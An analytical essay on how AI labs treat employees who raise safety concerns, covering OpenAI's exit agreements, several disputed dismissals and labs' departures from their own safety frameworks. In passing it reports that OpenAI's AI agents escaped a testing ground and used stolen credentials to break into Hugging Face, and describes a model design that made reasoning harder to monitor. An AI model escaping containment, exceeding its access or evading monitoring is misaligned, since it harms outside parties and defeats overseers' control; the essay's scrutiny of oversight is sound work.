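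Achiam also said that lab staff had always been free to discuss AI's dangers in public as long as they kept the company's secrets. But OpenAI's exit terms had restricted even criticism based entirely on public information.

### The complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission

In July 2024 the dispute reached the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and restricts agreements that discourage people from reporting to it. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024) reports that whistleblowers had filed a complaint and were urging the commissioners to investigate OpenAI's past nondisclosure agreements and review the company's attempts to fix them. Their letter to the SEC's chair was sent on behalf of "one or more" anonymous people, so it is unclear how many were involved.

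Senator Warren's office quotes four alleged violations by OpenAI. The company's nondisparagement clauses had no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC. Staff needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. They also had to keep agreements secret even when those agreements broke securities law, and to give up payments that Congress intended as an incentive to report.

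The 2024 exit release supports these allegations only in part. It expressly allowed employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but required them to waive any money they might recover if an agency pursued a claim on their behalf. Another paragraph barred them from disclosing proprietary information without written consent from the chief operating officer. A lawyer might well conclude that the permission to talk to agencies overrode this ban, but an employee with seven days to sign and no lawyer could easily have missed that. The whistleblowers also complained about other contracts, including employment agreements, which may have been stricter.

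Republican senator Grassley (2024) asked OpenAI how many SEC investigations it had faced since 2023 and how many employees had requested permission to give information to federal authorities. The second number would help show how often staff tried to report outside the company, but it would leave out anyone who was afraid to ask. No outcome of the complaint is publicly known.

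## Dismissals of AI staff who raised safety concerns

OpenAI may never have carried out the threat in its exit contracts, but a dismissal is a penalty that colleagues can see, though often without knowing the reason. In four cases between 2020 and 2026, Google or OpenAI parted with a total of six people who had raised concerns about the company's AI or security. Each time the company gave another reason for the departure, which the people involved rejected.

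Five questions help judge whether a company fairly dismissed an employee who had raised safety concerns. Was the rule written down before the employee supposedly broke it? How did the company treat other employees who did the same thing? Did it give its reasons in writing? Who investigated? Could the employee appeal to someone who had no part in the decision? The questions about other employees, investigators and appeals correspond to Leventhal's criteria for fair procedures: consistency, lack of bias and correctability. Written rules and reasons matter because a company can't easily change them later to justify removing a particular person.

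Most of the available explanations for why AI staff who raised safety concerns were dismissed come from people with a stake in the matter. Employers seldom discuss personnel files, so the dismissed employee's account is usually more detailed, but the employee may leave out facts that weaken their case.

### Timnit Gebru at Google

Timnit Gebru co-led Google's Ethical AI team. In 2020 she and several colleagues wrote a paper on the risks of large language models. Google managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions, including that Google tell her who had reviewed the paper, and said that if Google refused them she would agree on a date to leave. In December, Google wrote that it accepted her resignation with immediate effect. It also objected to an email she had sent colleagues criticizing the company's diversity efforts. Gebru says that she never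 resigned and that Google fired her.

Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored relevant research and had arrived one day before its deadline, although Google required two weeks for review. In response, Google Walkout for Real Change, a group of employees, cited figures from the company's approval system and found that nearly half of all papers were submitted with a day's notice or less. A Google researcher added that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive information and never for the quality of the literature review.

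Those figures allow a comparison with how Google treated other papers, which is rare in disputes like this. They make it hard to believe that lateness alone explains what happened. Google could reply that most late papers were harmless and that it objected to the content of this one, or to the ultimatum. But if managers invoke a deadline only when they dislike a paper, they are enforcing it based on the paper's viewpoint.

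Gebru also complained that a manager would only read her the criticisms from a confidential document, without saying who had written them. Google later reviewed her departure internally and changed some of its procedures, but did not publish its findings. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes her firing as a variant of a familiar cycle, in which executives back an ethics team, lose interest as commercial pressure grows, and eliminate the team in a reorganization once its members speak out.

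### Leopold Aschenbrenner at OpenAI

In April 2024, OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI more capable than people. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive.

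*OpenAI #8*, a post by the blogger thezvi, summarizes a podcast interview in which Aschenbrenner gave his side. He wrote a memo warning that OpenAI was poorly protected against espionage, especially by China. After a major security incident, he shared it with the board, and human resources gave him an official warning for doing so. Investigators later questioned him at length about his views on safety and his team's loyalty to the company. He says that when OpenAI fired him, it told him he would have received only a warning if not for the memo.

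OpenAI's official reason for firing Leopold Aschenbrenner was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. He says he had removed the confidential parts. OpenAI pointed to a line about planning for human-level AI in 2027 or 2028, which he says was already public. The company also found him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember everyone he had sent the document to, and it objected to his discussing AI policy with outsiders. According to thezvi, several dozen former colleagues confirmed that such discussions were normal at OpenAI.

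Aschenbrenner is the only source for the claim that OpenAI told him his memo to the board had turned a warning into a dismissal. If OpenAI did say this, there is a strong case that it retaliated against him, even if he broke the confidentiality rule. A company can punish a real offence more heavily because the offender also complained to the board. In June 2024 thezvi took OpenAI's failure to deny Aschenbrenner's claims as a bad sign. The following month OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

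OpenAI fired him shortly before his first equity, worth nearly $1 million, was due. It offered him the equity if he signed the exit documents, but he refused.

### The executive who opposed "adult mode"

Much less evidence is available about the January 2026 case. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed "adult mode", a plan to let ChatGPT produce sexual content for adults. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, write that the firing came within weeks of her objecting to the launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said that her departure was unrelated to any concern she had raised, and that she had discriminated against a male employee on the basis of sex. She flatly denies the allegation.

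The alleged offence has no connection with secrecy or safety, and whether she mistreated a colleague is a separate question from whether she was right about children. To judge the case, an outsider would need the complaint, the witnesses' accounts, and a record of how OpenAI had dealt with other managers accused of similar conduct. An access log wouldn't help. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to keep all of that evidence private, since publishing it could expose the person who complained.

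Sayidali and colleagues, who argue for stronger whistleblower laws, say that almost nobody can prove a firing like this was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will notice. They may be right about how staff react, but OpenAI would have nearly as much trouble proving that it had not retaliated, and a sceptical employee would probably react the same way to a justified dismissal.

### Balesni, Korbak and Wang at OpenAI

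On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak worked on monitorability, which is how well people can detect dangerous behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts. Wang co-led a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe enough to use. She also coined the term "pacing" for a deliberate slowing of AI development. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by all three, says that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that popularized the term.

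Part of their work involved outside groups. ABC News reported that in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a testing ground and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examine what had happened. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they were given six days. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. So OpenAI had told at least one of the three to discuss sensitive matters with an outside group, and the dispute is about how much he could discuss.

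An article published on 1 September by The Information, a technology news site, set off OpenAI's inquiry. It was about the company's Astra model, whose design was said to improve performance while making its reasoning less visible to people. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarizes reporting by the Wall Street Journal. That month its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood.

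Constantin (2026) recounts in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that the security team found disappearing messages, which Signal deletes after a set time, switched on in the chats with Greenblatt. Many people use that setting out of ordinary caution, but it also suits someone who is leaking. Once the messages are gone, an investigator can't tell whether they contained gossip or a model's design, and an innocent employee has lost the evidence that would have cleared her. OpenAI has not published any message in which one of the three gave away a secret.

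Inspecting personal phones is the kind of intrusion into private messages that Leventhal's ethicality criterion addresses. A request from the security team is also hard to decline, because refusing may look like guilt. The company's best defence is that a leak over Signal leaves no trace on company systems, so it had nowhere else to look.

#### What OpenAI told them

OpenAI gave the three different explanations. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. The stated reason was how he had communicated with METR, but he says he got no details of what he had said or when, and nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to third-party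 safety organizations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. The reason given for Wang's dismissal was that she had opened an executive's email.

Their letter, dated 8 October, answers each charge. Korbak tried to follow the policies as they then stood, but the Hugging Face investigation had no precedent and OpenAI was still writing them as it went. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments not to build models whose reasoning people can't monitor. He says he did this in discussion with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it, but IT did not. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

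All three deny leaking to The Information and say the article damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They also mention an allegation about a shared board-level memo, which they heard only as a rumour. They say they couldn't respond to it because OpenAI never raised it with them.

Wang's defence is easier to check than Balesni's because it depends on an IT request, a login record and a message to an executive, all of which OpenAI presumably has. Balesni's depends on what several senior people understood him to be doing, and on whether he judged correctly which details were sensitive. Even an honest employee is poorly placed to make that judgment alone about a document he wants to share. The letter doesn't mention Signal or Greenblatt, although Balesni has separately written that he never shared company intellectual property.

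#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded publicly the next day. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes its statement that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI said the firings were not about safety concerns or speaking out. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics.

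OpenAI's phrase "clear policies" and the researchers' claim that policies were still changing may both be accurate. A ban on sharing model designs can be clear in general but unclear for an employee whose job is to explain those models' behaviour to METR. This ambiguity would help Korbak's case more than the others'. The unfinished rules for the Hugging Face investigation have nothing to do with Wang's access to an inbox, and little to do with anything Balesni or Korbak may have written to Greenblatt about Astra.

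The researchers had ended their letter by recommending that OpenAI keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve the monitorability of its models, and continue supporting open discussion with outside researchers. As part of the third recommendation, they asked OpenAI to set out clearly how staff may work with outside groups. In an internal memo that the company gave to NPR, an unnamed OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations and did not fire people for raising concerns. This agreement is awkward because the third recommendation implies that staff need clearer rules about outside groups, while OpenAI insists that the rules three people broke were clear.

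The differing explanations could also count against OpenAI, because employers who give a false reason often fail to keep it consistent, but the three people may have done different things. Korbak's account is harder for OpenAI to explain. He says the company gave his communication with METR as its only reason, but OpenAI did not link the firings to METR when it spoke to Forlini.

#### The letter from House Democrats

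Representative Greg Casar of Texas called the firings outrageous within days, before anyone outside the company knew what the three had supposedly shared. On 29 October, he and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman, asking him to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place. They cited warnings that executives had reportedly set aside months before the Hugging Face breach.

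The lawmakers gave OpenAI until 13 November to answer 11 sets of questions, Constantin reports. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. These are the right questions about the charge. However, the lawmakers assume a good deal that the researchers deny when they describe the three in the letter as "apparent whistleblowers" fired for sharing information with an outside group. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to any outsider.

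A letter from individual members of Congress does not oblige a company to reply, and as of early December 2026, OpenAI is not publicly known to have answered. No lawsuit by the researchers or independent review of the dismissals is publicly known either. They worried that OpenAI would use the firings to end its work with METR, but so far it has not, and METR was among the outside assessors that started working on site at OpenAI in November.

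### The security case for strict confidentiality

Labs have secrets worth stealing, and Aschenbrenner's own memo was about how badly OpenAI guarded them. On 9 October 2026, the day after the researchers published their letter, authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its model weights, according to TechSpot (2026), and the engineer has pleaded not guilty. The arrest came eight days after the dismissals, so it can't have prompted them, although Free Press Journal places it before them. If the accusation is true, however, OpenAI was right to take the threat from insiders seriously.

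There is also a safety argument for guarding this information. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, and the security team suspected a leak of model designs. If Astra's design does make a model more capable and harder to monitor, a competitor who learned how it works could copy it, and two companies would then be building the kind of model that Balesni and Korbak had been trying to prevent. However, keeping a design secret also prevents outside researchers from warning about it.

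After the firings, OpenAI said that its work required "a high degree" of trust, ABC News reported. Achiam's objection to the "Right to Warn" letter was also based on trust. On this view, strict secrecy makes open argument inside a lab possible, because nobody will speak frankly in a meeting if a colleague may pass on what was said.

Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, reserved judgment on the firings but thought that sharing information with private safety groups was not legally protected and probably shouldn't be. A limit like this seems reasonable. If every employee could decide which outsiders should know a secret, the company would have no consistent disclosure policy, and a spy could claim to be a whistleblower.

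The argument justifies a strict rule and a serious penalty for breaking it, but it does much less to justify how OpenAI seems to have applied the rule. Korbak already knew whatever secrets he had supposedly mishandled, so telling him in writing which message was the problem would have leaked nothing. Secrecy also would not have prevented a hearing before someone outside the security team or an appeal to a board member.

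Koch et al. (2026) argue more broadly, in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, that OpenAI polices its safety staff strictly but not its own conduct. On 12 September, Altman called employee-like access for outside evaluators "a great idea", and the company's president later signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with such evaluators. Two days after the signing, OpenAI fired its contact for one of them. It had also kept quiet for weeks about at least one intrusion by its agents, until outside investigators found it.

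If the company had a duty to disclose the incidents sooner, its delay is an example of uneven enforcement between kinds of rule. The point about evaluators is weaker, because a bank that opens its books to an auditor can still fire a clerk who texts account details to someone at the auditor's firm. But a bank would normally have told the clerk in advance which questions to answer and through which channel, and the researchers say they lacked such clear instructions. Koch and the co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are no more neutral than OpenAI.

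### Five questions across the four cases

The table gives what is publicly known. Much of it rests on one side's word.

| Question | Gebru (2020) | Aschenbrenner (2024) | OpenAI executive (January 2026) | Balesni, Korbak and Wang (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the rule written? | Google cited a two-week notice period, but it is unclear how formal it was | Unclear whether any written rule covered redacted documents | Probably, since the law also bans sex discrimination | OpenAI says clear policies existed; the three say some were still changing |
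| How did comparators fare? | Nearly half of papers came in with a day's notice or less | Former colleagues reportedly called his outside discussions normal | Unknown | The three say they followed normal practice; no records are public |
| Were reasons in writing? | Yes, in the email accepting her resignation | Unknown | Unknown | Korbak says no; unclear for the others |
| Who investigated? | Google, in an unpublished internal review after she left | OpenAI | Unknown | OpenAI's security team |
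| Was there an appeal? | None known | None known | None known | None known |

The lack of public information about a dismissal doesn't show that the process was unfair. OpenAI may have given the executive a detailed letter and a hearing, and she would have no duty to disclose either. In their letter to the board's Safety and Security Committee and two advisory groups, the three researchers asked for policy changes but not for their jobs back, so the letter was not an appeal against their dismissals.

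### Why timing proves little

Each of these departures followed a complaint or a campaign. How strongly that timing suggests the complaint was the cause depends on how often the employee complained.

Suppose a safety researcher raises concerns at random moments, once a month on average. If her company fires her for an unrelated reason, the chance that she raised at least one concern in the preceding month is 1 − *e*⁻¹, or about 63%. If companies that retaliate always do so within a month, seeing a dismissal within a month after a concern would multiply the odds of retaliation by only 1/0.63, or about 1.6. For an employee who has raised one concern in two years, the chance of that timing by accident is 1 in 24, so the same sequence would multiply the odds by 24.

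Safety researchers are close to the first kind of employee, because the company pays them to raise concerns. Almost any date on which OpenAI fired Balesni or Korbak would have come soon after some disagreement about monitorability. The article about Astra also gives an innocent explanation for why the inquiry began in September. The timing of the January case would be more informative if the executive seldom objected to launches, but nobody has said how often she objected. An employer could also wait six months before retaliating, so a long gap wouldn't prove innocence.

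Comparing dismissed employees with colleagues who did the same thing is more informative, as the figures from Google suggest. For Korbak, the ideal comparison is with a colleague who spoke to METR in the same way but had no record of criticizing the company. For Wang, it is with someone who opened a misdirected email in an inbox that IT had failed to disconnect. If OpenAI gave that person only a reminder, opening the email does not alone explain Wang's dismissal.

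Fair enforcement depends on who is investigated as well as on the penalty. If the security team asked everyone who knew Astra's design to unlock their phones, the search was even-handed. If it asked only people who had campaigned for monitorability, the search could have been biased even if it found real violations, because it would have missed any similar violations by their colleagues.

Even good evidence about how comparable employees were treated can be hard to interpret when the numbers are small. In a hypothetical case, 20 employees had similar Signal chats with outsiders and OpenAI fired three, all of them campaigners. If ten of the 20 were campaigners, choosing three at random would produce that result about 11% of the time, which is suspicious but no more. If only five were, it would happen less than 1% of the time. An outsider therefore needs to know how many of the people who did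 the same thing were campaigners.

Criticism was common at OpenAI. Hundreds of people petitioned for slower development, and there is no sign that the company tried to dismiss them, so calling for a slowdown was apparently not enough to lose a job there. OpenAI may still tolerate criticism but punish close contact with outside safety groups, a narrower suspicion that fits the researchers' complaint better. The House Democrats' question about other dismissed staff could reveal more people in the same position as the three, but it wouldn't identify employees who acted similarly but kept their jobs.

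### Evidence of a chilling effect

The three researchers say that the firings have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. Wang wrote that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside groups "could be next, without being told why". This is plausible, and deterrence theory and fairness heuristic theory would both predict it. But the researchers no longer work at OpenAI and have an interest in showing that their dismissal did harm, which weakens their claim as evidence.

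Other evidence is thin. The research leader's memo suggests that someone in management thought staff needed reassurance. Forlini describes controversy over the firings continuing within the company a week later. METR declined to comment to NPR, but it depends on labs for access and might have declined whatever it thought.

The complaint is also older than these dismissals. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff trying to publish research about the risks of human-level AI. He linked it to the communications and lobbying departments' growing influence over what researchers could publish, not to anyone's dismissal. Four current employees signed the "Right to Warn" letter anonymously less than two months after OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner. But they had also just learned about the exit contracts, so their anonymity can't be attributed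 to his case alone.

Nobody has published the figures needed to measure the effect, such as how many concerns OpenAI staff raised internally, or how many staff contacted outside researchers, in the months before and after 1 October. The effect could be large or close to zero.

Public warnings would be a poor substitute for those figures, because people also speak out for reasons unrelated to how their employer treats them. In September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic resigned and warned publicly about where the technology was heading, which drew lawmakers' attention. A dismissal did not trigger this warning. According to NPR, the Hugging Face breach, which had happened at a competitor, contributed to the decision to resign. Any rise in public warnings after the October firings would also be hard to interpret, because OpenAI dismissed the three researchers in the same week that it was alerting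 more than 100 organizations to its agents' misbehaviour.

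## Exceptions AI labs make to their own safety rules

OpenAI has fired people for what it called breaches of its confidentiality rules. To judge whether labs are as strict about safety, staff can look at the times when a lab departed from its own tests, reviews and promises. Such exceptions fall into four types. Tarn's rule that no model ships before staff have finished the biosecurity tests can illustrate them:

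- *A rule amended openly in advance.* Tarn publishes a new framework without the biosecurity tests, and explains why, before the next launch. Anyone can read it and object.
- *A recorded waiver.* Tarn keeps the rule but lets one model ship without the tests, and writes down who agreed to this and why. Staff can check the decision if Tarn lets them see the record.
- *An unrecorded breach.* The model ships without the tests and nobody writes anything down. Only the people involved know, until one of them talks.
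- *A disputed reading.* Tarn maintains that the rule never covered this kind of model, and critics read the same sentence differently.

It can be hard to tell which type of exception a case is, because a company caught breaking a rule has a strong incentive to argue that the rule didn't apply. Unrecorded breaches become known only when someone discloses them, so the known cases are a poor guide to how common such breaches are.

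### The Bing test in India

Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft says the board's processes date to 2021 and that the board reviewed GPT-4. In 2022, Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India. Daniel Kokotajlo later told the New York Times, in an article carried by NZ Herald, that some OpenAI employees believed this version contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft didn't get the board's approval before the test. By his account, the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

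Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, replied that the India tests had not used any OpenAI model. This was consistent with Microsoft's statement to Semafor in February 2023 that it had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. Platformer noted that the India test was Kokotajlo's only specific complaint and that Microsoft denied it. Microsoft later reversed its account, acknowledging that Bing had run a small test with results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed it beforehand. According to Senator Warren's office, the reversal followed Kokotajlo's disclosure and pressure from the press.

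The test was therefore an unrecorded breach, and the evidence for it is unusually good because the company responsible admitted it. But Microsoft ran the test, and no public evidence shows that OpenAI's executives approved it. Microsoft has not publicly explained why it left the board out. Shaw said that a "predecessor" to the board had approved GPT-4 for its release in early 2023, so part of the reason may be that engineers in 2022 were unsure whose approval a small test needed.

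OpenAI's directors apparently learned of the test by chance. According to a Wall Street Journal account adapted from Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), an employee stopped a director in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting. Neither Sam Altman nor OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had mentioned the test at it. Windows Central summarizes the account as describing a major breach of confidence.

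The employee in the hallway did what a lab should want by taking the problem to someone with authority over the chief executive. It is less reassuring that the report depended on a chance encounter. Other people at OpenAI also knew about the test, and it is unknown how many of them tried to tell a director.

### What directors and executives heard about safety reviews

OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 and rehired him within days. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to remove him, said in 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, which made it "basically impossible" to know how well they were working (Fortune, 2024). For example, Hagey reports that Altman told the directors the joint safety board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval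 for only one. If OpenAI released the other two without approval, those releases were unrecorded breaches of the review rule. If it held them back until the board had reviewed them, nobody broke the rule, but the directors had still received false information.

A second account comes from Mira Murati's testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said that when she was the company's chief technology officer, Altman wrongly told her the legal team had cleared a new model to bypass the safety board, according to Futurism's *Under Oath*. AI Directory adds that she checked with Jason Kwon, whose account differed from Altman's, and sent the model through the board anyway. On this account, the exception never happened because a senior executive checked. A junior engineer told the same thing by the chief executive would have found it much harder to call the lawyers.

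Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further, arguing that Altman released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review after falsely telling others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. If Molo and Murati meant the same model, they can't both be right. Murati is more credible because she was there and testified under oath, while Molo was arguing for a client.

Altman rejected the testimony that he had been dishonest, according to Fortune (2026). In 2024 OpenAI responded to Toner by citing an independent review, which had concluded that concerns about product safety were not the basis for the board's decision to fire Altman. That conclusion does not establish whether what he told the directors was true. The accusations are also less independent of one another than they look. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, the former chief scientist testified that much of the material in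 his memo against Altman had come from Murati.

The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that another former director, Tasha McCauley, testified that the board was hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people were "copying" Altman's dishonest behaviour. A leader's exceptions to safety rules would be dangerous for a similar reason, because staff who see a leader bend a rule start bending it themselves. But McCauley was passing on what others had told the board, and she was describing dishonesty in general, so her testimony doesn't show that anyone skipped a test because Altman had.

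### The 20% promise and Leike's resignation

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team under Sutskever and Jan Leike. The company promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to controlling AI much more capable than people. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people, that the team had never come close to getting that share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for more computing power.

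Even the people involved were unsure how to count the 20%. If OpenAI had spread it evenly over four years, the team would have received about 4% of the July 2023 total in its first ten months (20% × 10/48). But OpenAI could have provided 1% by then, left the rest for the fourth year, and still kept its promise, so nobody could have proved a breach before the summer of 2027.

When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he had been disagreeing with its leadership about the company's core priorities for some time, "until we finally reached a breaking point" (Fortune, 2024). He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team within days and spread its work across other research groups.

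That July, Senator Schatz's office (2024) published a letter from senators asking whether OpenAI still planned to honour the commitment. The company answered that it had committed at least 20% of its computing resources to safety work across the whole company, not to a single team. This promise is easier to keep, because much routine product safety work would count towards it. The original announcement had named a particular research problem, so the critics' reading is more natural. Still, OpenAI never published how much computing power the team received, and the reported shortfall is based on Leike's complaint and anonymous sources.

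### Rushed tests and an ambiguous sentence

Another dispute that month was over how thoroughly OpenAI had followed its process. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* summarizes a Washington Post report that OpenAI had fitted its tests for catastrophic risks into one week to meet a launch date. Staff received invitations to the launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them told the Post anonymously. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

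Both sides could be telling the truth, because a lab can run every required test too quickly to learn much. OpenAI's first framework, published five months earlier, also let the board hold back a model that executives had judged safe, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases* (2023). That power is of little use if the directors don't hear that the safety team felt rushed.

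A sharper dispute followed in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards the framework required against a model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. The group read the framework as requiring these safeguards for any model with a high cybersecurity rating. OpenAI replied that they were required only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal by itself for a long time, and that this model had not shown that ability. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it would clarify it, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, thought it was perfectly clear.

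OpenAI also had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, so it used other tests as proxies. Even under the company's own reading of the rule, its conclusion that the rule didn't apply was a judgment call.

California's SB 53 provides for fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own safety framework, but it is unclear what counts as a violation, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). A company facing such a fine has a motive to find its rules ambiguous. The ambiguity also makes it awkward for an engineer to report a violation internally, because whether her report holds up may depend on which interpretation the lawyers later choose.

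A lab can contradict its stated aims without making an exception to its rules. Koch and co-authors complain that OpenAI shipped GPT-6 Astra, which its own documentation describes as harder to monitor, two days after its chief scientist said he wanted to prevent a race towards models that nobody can monitor. The chief scientist had expressed a wish, and Koch and co-authors identify no rule that the release broke. Staff may be as disappointed as they would be by a broken rule, but they would have nothing to cite in a complaint.

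### Rewriting the frameworks

Anthropic has made most changes to its Responsible Scaling Policy publicly. When it replaced the original 2023 version in October 2024, it also admitted some lapses in following that version, including a set of tests that staff had finished three days late. It said staff had used the extra days to improve the tests and that the risk had been minimal. This delay is the closest example here to a recorded waiver, though Anthropic disclosed it publicly only afterwards.

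Anthropic made a smaller amendment in May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections. The amended security standard no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Defending against trusted employees who already have access is very hard, so the original standard may have been unrealistic. But the timing makes it hard to rule out that Anthropic had missed its target.

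In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's original commitment to pause on its own when protections weren't ready, and replaced it with published safety goals and regular risk reports. The company's main argument was that if one careful developer stopped while its competitors carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world might end up less safe. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping wouldn't have helped anyone. Three more versions had followed by early July.

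OpenAI's 2025 framework allows it to adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the change doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Using this clause would create something like a recorded waiver with a public notice. OpenAI has not announced any use of it.

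The clause stops OpenAI's safeguards from falling below those of its least careful competitor, but they could still fall a long way. Suppose safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and two competitors at 7 and 3. If the competitor at 3 releases a dangerous model, the clause could allow OpenAI to drop to 4, and a similar clause could allow the competitor at 7 to do the same. Stelling and colleagues found that several developers measure risk against their competitors, and warn that this could weaken standards everywhere.

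One assessment scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" qualified important steps, including pausing development. A company that words its rules this way seldom needs to make an exception, because the rules already let it choose whether to act.

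### Why safety rules have to be revisable

There is a good argument for letting labs rewrite their rules. The people who drafted the first frameworks had to guess what future models could do and which tests would detect it, and some guesses were bound to be wrong. Staff who have to run a pointless test for the sake of consistency will learn to treat the framework as an empty formality, much as workers at the gypsum plant Gouldner studied treated the no-smoking rule. Despite their criticism, Stelling and colleagues accept that discretion may be pragmatic given the technical uncertainty, and that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

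Rigid rules can also distort the evidence. If crossing a threshold means stopping work for a year, everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the model falls just short. A lab that can revise the threshold can at least report the result honestly and then debate what to do.

The argument for an exception is strongest when a lab has learned something about its own tests or models, and weaker when only a competitor's behaviour has changed. Anthropic and OpenAI can fairly reply that holding a model back does little good if three other companies are about to release its equal, but unfortunately each of those companies can make the same argument about the others.

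A lab may loosen its rules because it has learned something or because it is giving in to pressure. If the first rules were deliberately cautious, honest learning would mostly loosen them, so the timing of a change and the reasons given for it are more useful evidence than its direction. Staff have more cause to trust an amendment that is based on test results and made months before any model approaches the threshold than one made in launch week. Stelling and colleagues want companies to publish a log of changes with the justification for each, which would help junior staff as well as outsiders.

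### Warnings before the Hugging Face breach

The most serious episode is hard to classify. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees emailed top executives, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to a New York Times report based partly on the emails and carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces a longer passage of the report, which includes the employees' statement that the company introduced no additional security protocols.

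*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) summarizes the same report in Chinese and includes OpenAI's response. Drew Pusateri, a spokesman, said the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, had slowed some of its development work, and recognized that it needed to improve faster. This general defence doesn't explain the answer the two employees received.

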